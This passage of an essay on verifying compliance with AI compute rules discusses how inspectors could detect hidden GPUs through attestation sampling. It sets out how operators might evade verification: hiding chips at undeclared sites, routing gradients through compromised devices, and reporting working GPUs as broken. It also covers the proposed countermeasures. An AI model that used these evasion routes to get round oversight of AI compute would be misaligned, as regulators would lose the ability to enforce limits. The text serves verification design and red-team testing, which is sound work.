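Inspectors can find hidden GPUs quickly if the GPUs are in the building. Suppose they pick *n* of the 1,200 at random, make each one attest, and look up its identifier in the declaration. The chance of missing all 200 undeclared GPUs is about

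$$\left(\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}200}\right)^{n}, \qquad \text{or roughly } 1\% \text{ for } n = 25.$$

If the 200 GPUs are at another site, picking more GPUs to check at this one will not find them. Finding the other site would take other evidence, such as satellite images, intelligence or a whistleblower's report. A secret project with 200 GPUs might need few staff, whereas OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's.

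Whether 200 hidden GPUs matter depends on the rule. At the training rate used earlier, they would take about four years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The largest developers have far more chips. An operator that declared 100,000 GPUs and hid 20,000 would omit the same share, but the hidden ones could reach that threshold in about two weeks.

Hidden GPUs could also contribute to a declared job. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. To counter this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that every chip require a certificate from another chip before exchanging data with it. Nvidia's eight-GPU modes do something similar within one server, but nobody tried to connect an undeclared GPU in any of the six cases.

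### A chip that does not answer

With a complete inventory, the regulator knows that 200 GPUs have not replied, but not why. Chips break, networks fail, and some data centers stay off the internet for security. A reply can also fail its checks for harmless reasons, as happened with the faulty measurement on Google Cloud's machines.

An operator could disguise cheating as ordinary failure by reporting a working GPU as broken and using it for something else. Attestation can't expose this because the GPU sends no attestation. If 1% of an operator's GPUs are normally out of service, then 10 out of 1,000 sending no attestations would not seem unusual, and neither would 1,000 out of 100,000.

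The proposed remedies are mostly rules. For location checks, O'Gara and colleagues suggest treating a slow reply as the worst case, so that if the reply doesn't establish that a chip is outside a restricted country, the chip counts as being inside one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests presuming that an operator who refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. For ambiguous signs, it proposes a gradual response that starts with a request for clarification and may lead to a focused investigation, a temporary pause or a partial penalty. Inspectors could also ask to see a random sample of the supposedly broken chips, which the operator would have to stop using in order to produce them.

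Licensing would make it less important to know why a chip has gone silent. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a regulator licenses each chip for a fixed amount of work, and the chip slows down or stops when the license runs out, so a silent chip soon becomes useless. AIGovTool's off-switch was a simple software version of this. Under either system, honest users lose access if the approving server fails, which could be very expensive for a data center full of GPUs. Many governments would also object to letting another country decide whether their chips run.

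None of the six cases tested any of this. In the evaluation pilots, a participant whose machine failed to attest had good reason to report the problem and fix it.

### Do evaluation pilots help with the other claims?

The case for more evaluation pilots is that any larger scheme will have to solve the same problems. A treaty inspector who wants to test a secret model has to check an enclave, agree on code, protect the weights and limit what leaves the machine, as OpenMined's and Google's participants had to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites OpenMined's 2024 pilot as an existing use of confidential computing, and lists pilot programs among the work that verification still needs. It recommends pilots first, then attacks by expert teams, and only then large-scale manufacture.

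Harack and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, judging that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe combines special-purpose verification devices inside data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked and can use for private computations. The evaluation pilots are a reasonable small-scale rehearsal for the shared data center. They help much less with the devices, which would have to watch the operator's ordinary work.

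The pilots tested how a developer can show an outsider something without revealing its secrets. Someone enforcing a compute limit instead wants to know what the developer did that it would prefer not to show. All the evaluation pilots had willing participants, so they did not test how the procedure performs when an operator restarts machines between reports or keeps some of them off the list.

The best argument for this reply is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* itself, which argues that a cheater will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of operators who falsified a declared evaluation but only 10% of those who used hidden chips. Better enclaves might raise the 95% to 99%, but a determined cheater would use hidden chips and still have only a 10% chance of being caught.

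The reply is convincing for treaties and compute limits, but some rules can be enforced without proof of the harder claims. If a law requires a developer to run a particular safety test before releasing a model, enforcing it requires proof that the test was run and that the public gets the same model. The evaluation pilots are directly relevant to such a law, even if the developer has thousands of other GPUs that never report.

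Testing the remaining claims would take an exercise with two teams. One would operate a data center, hide some of its GPUs, run forbidden jobs and let a few machines fail. The other would try to work out what had happened from attestations, power readings and purchase records. Lucid Computing's planned test bed comes closest, because outsiders will attack it.
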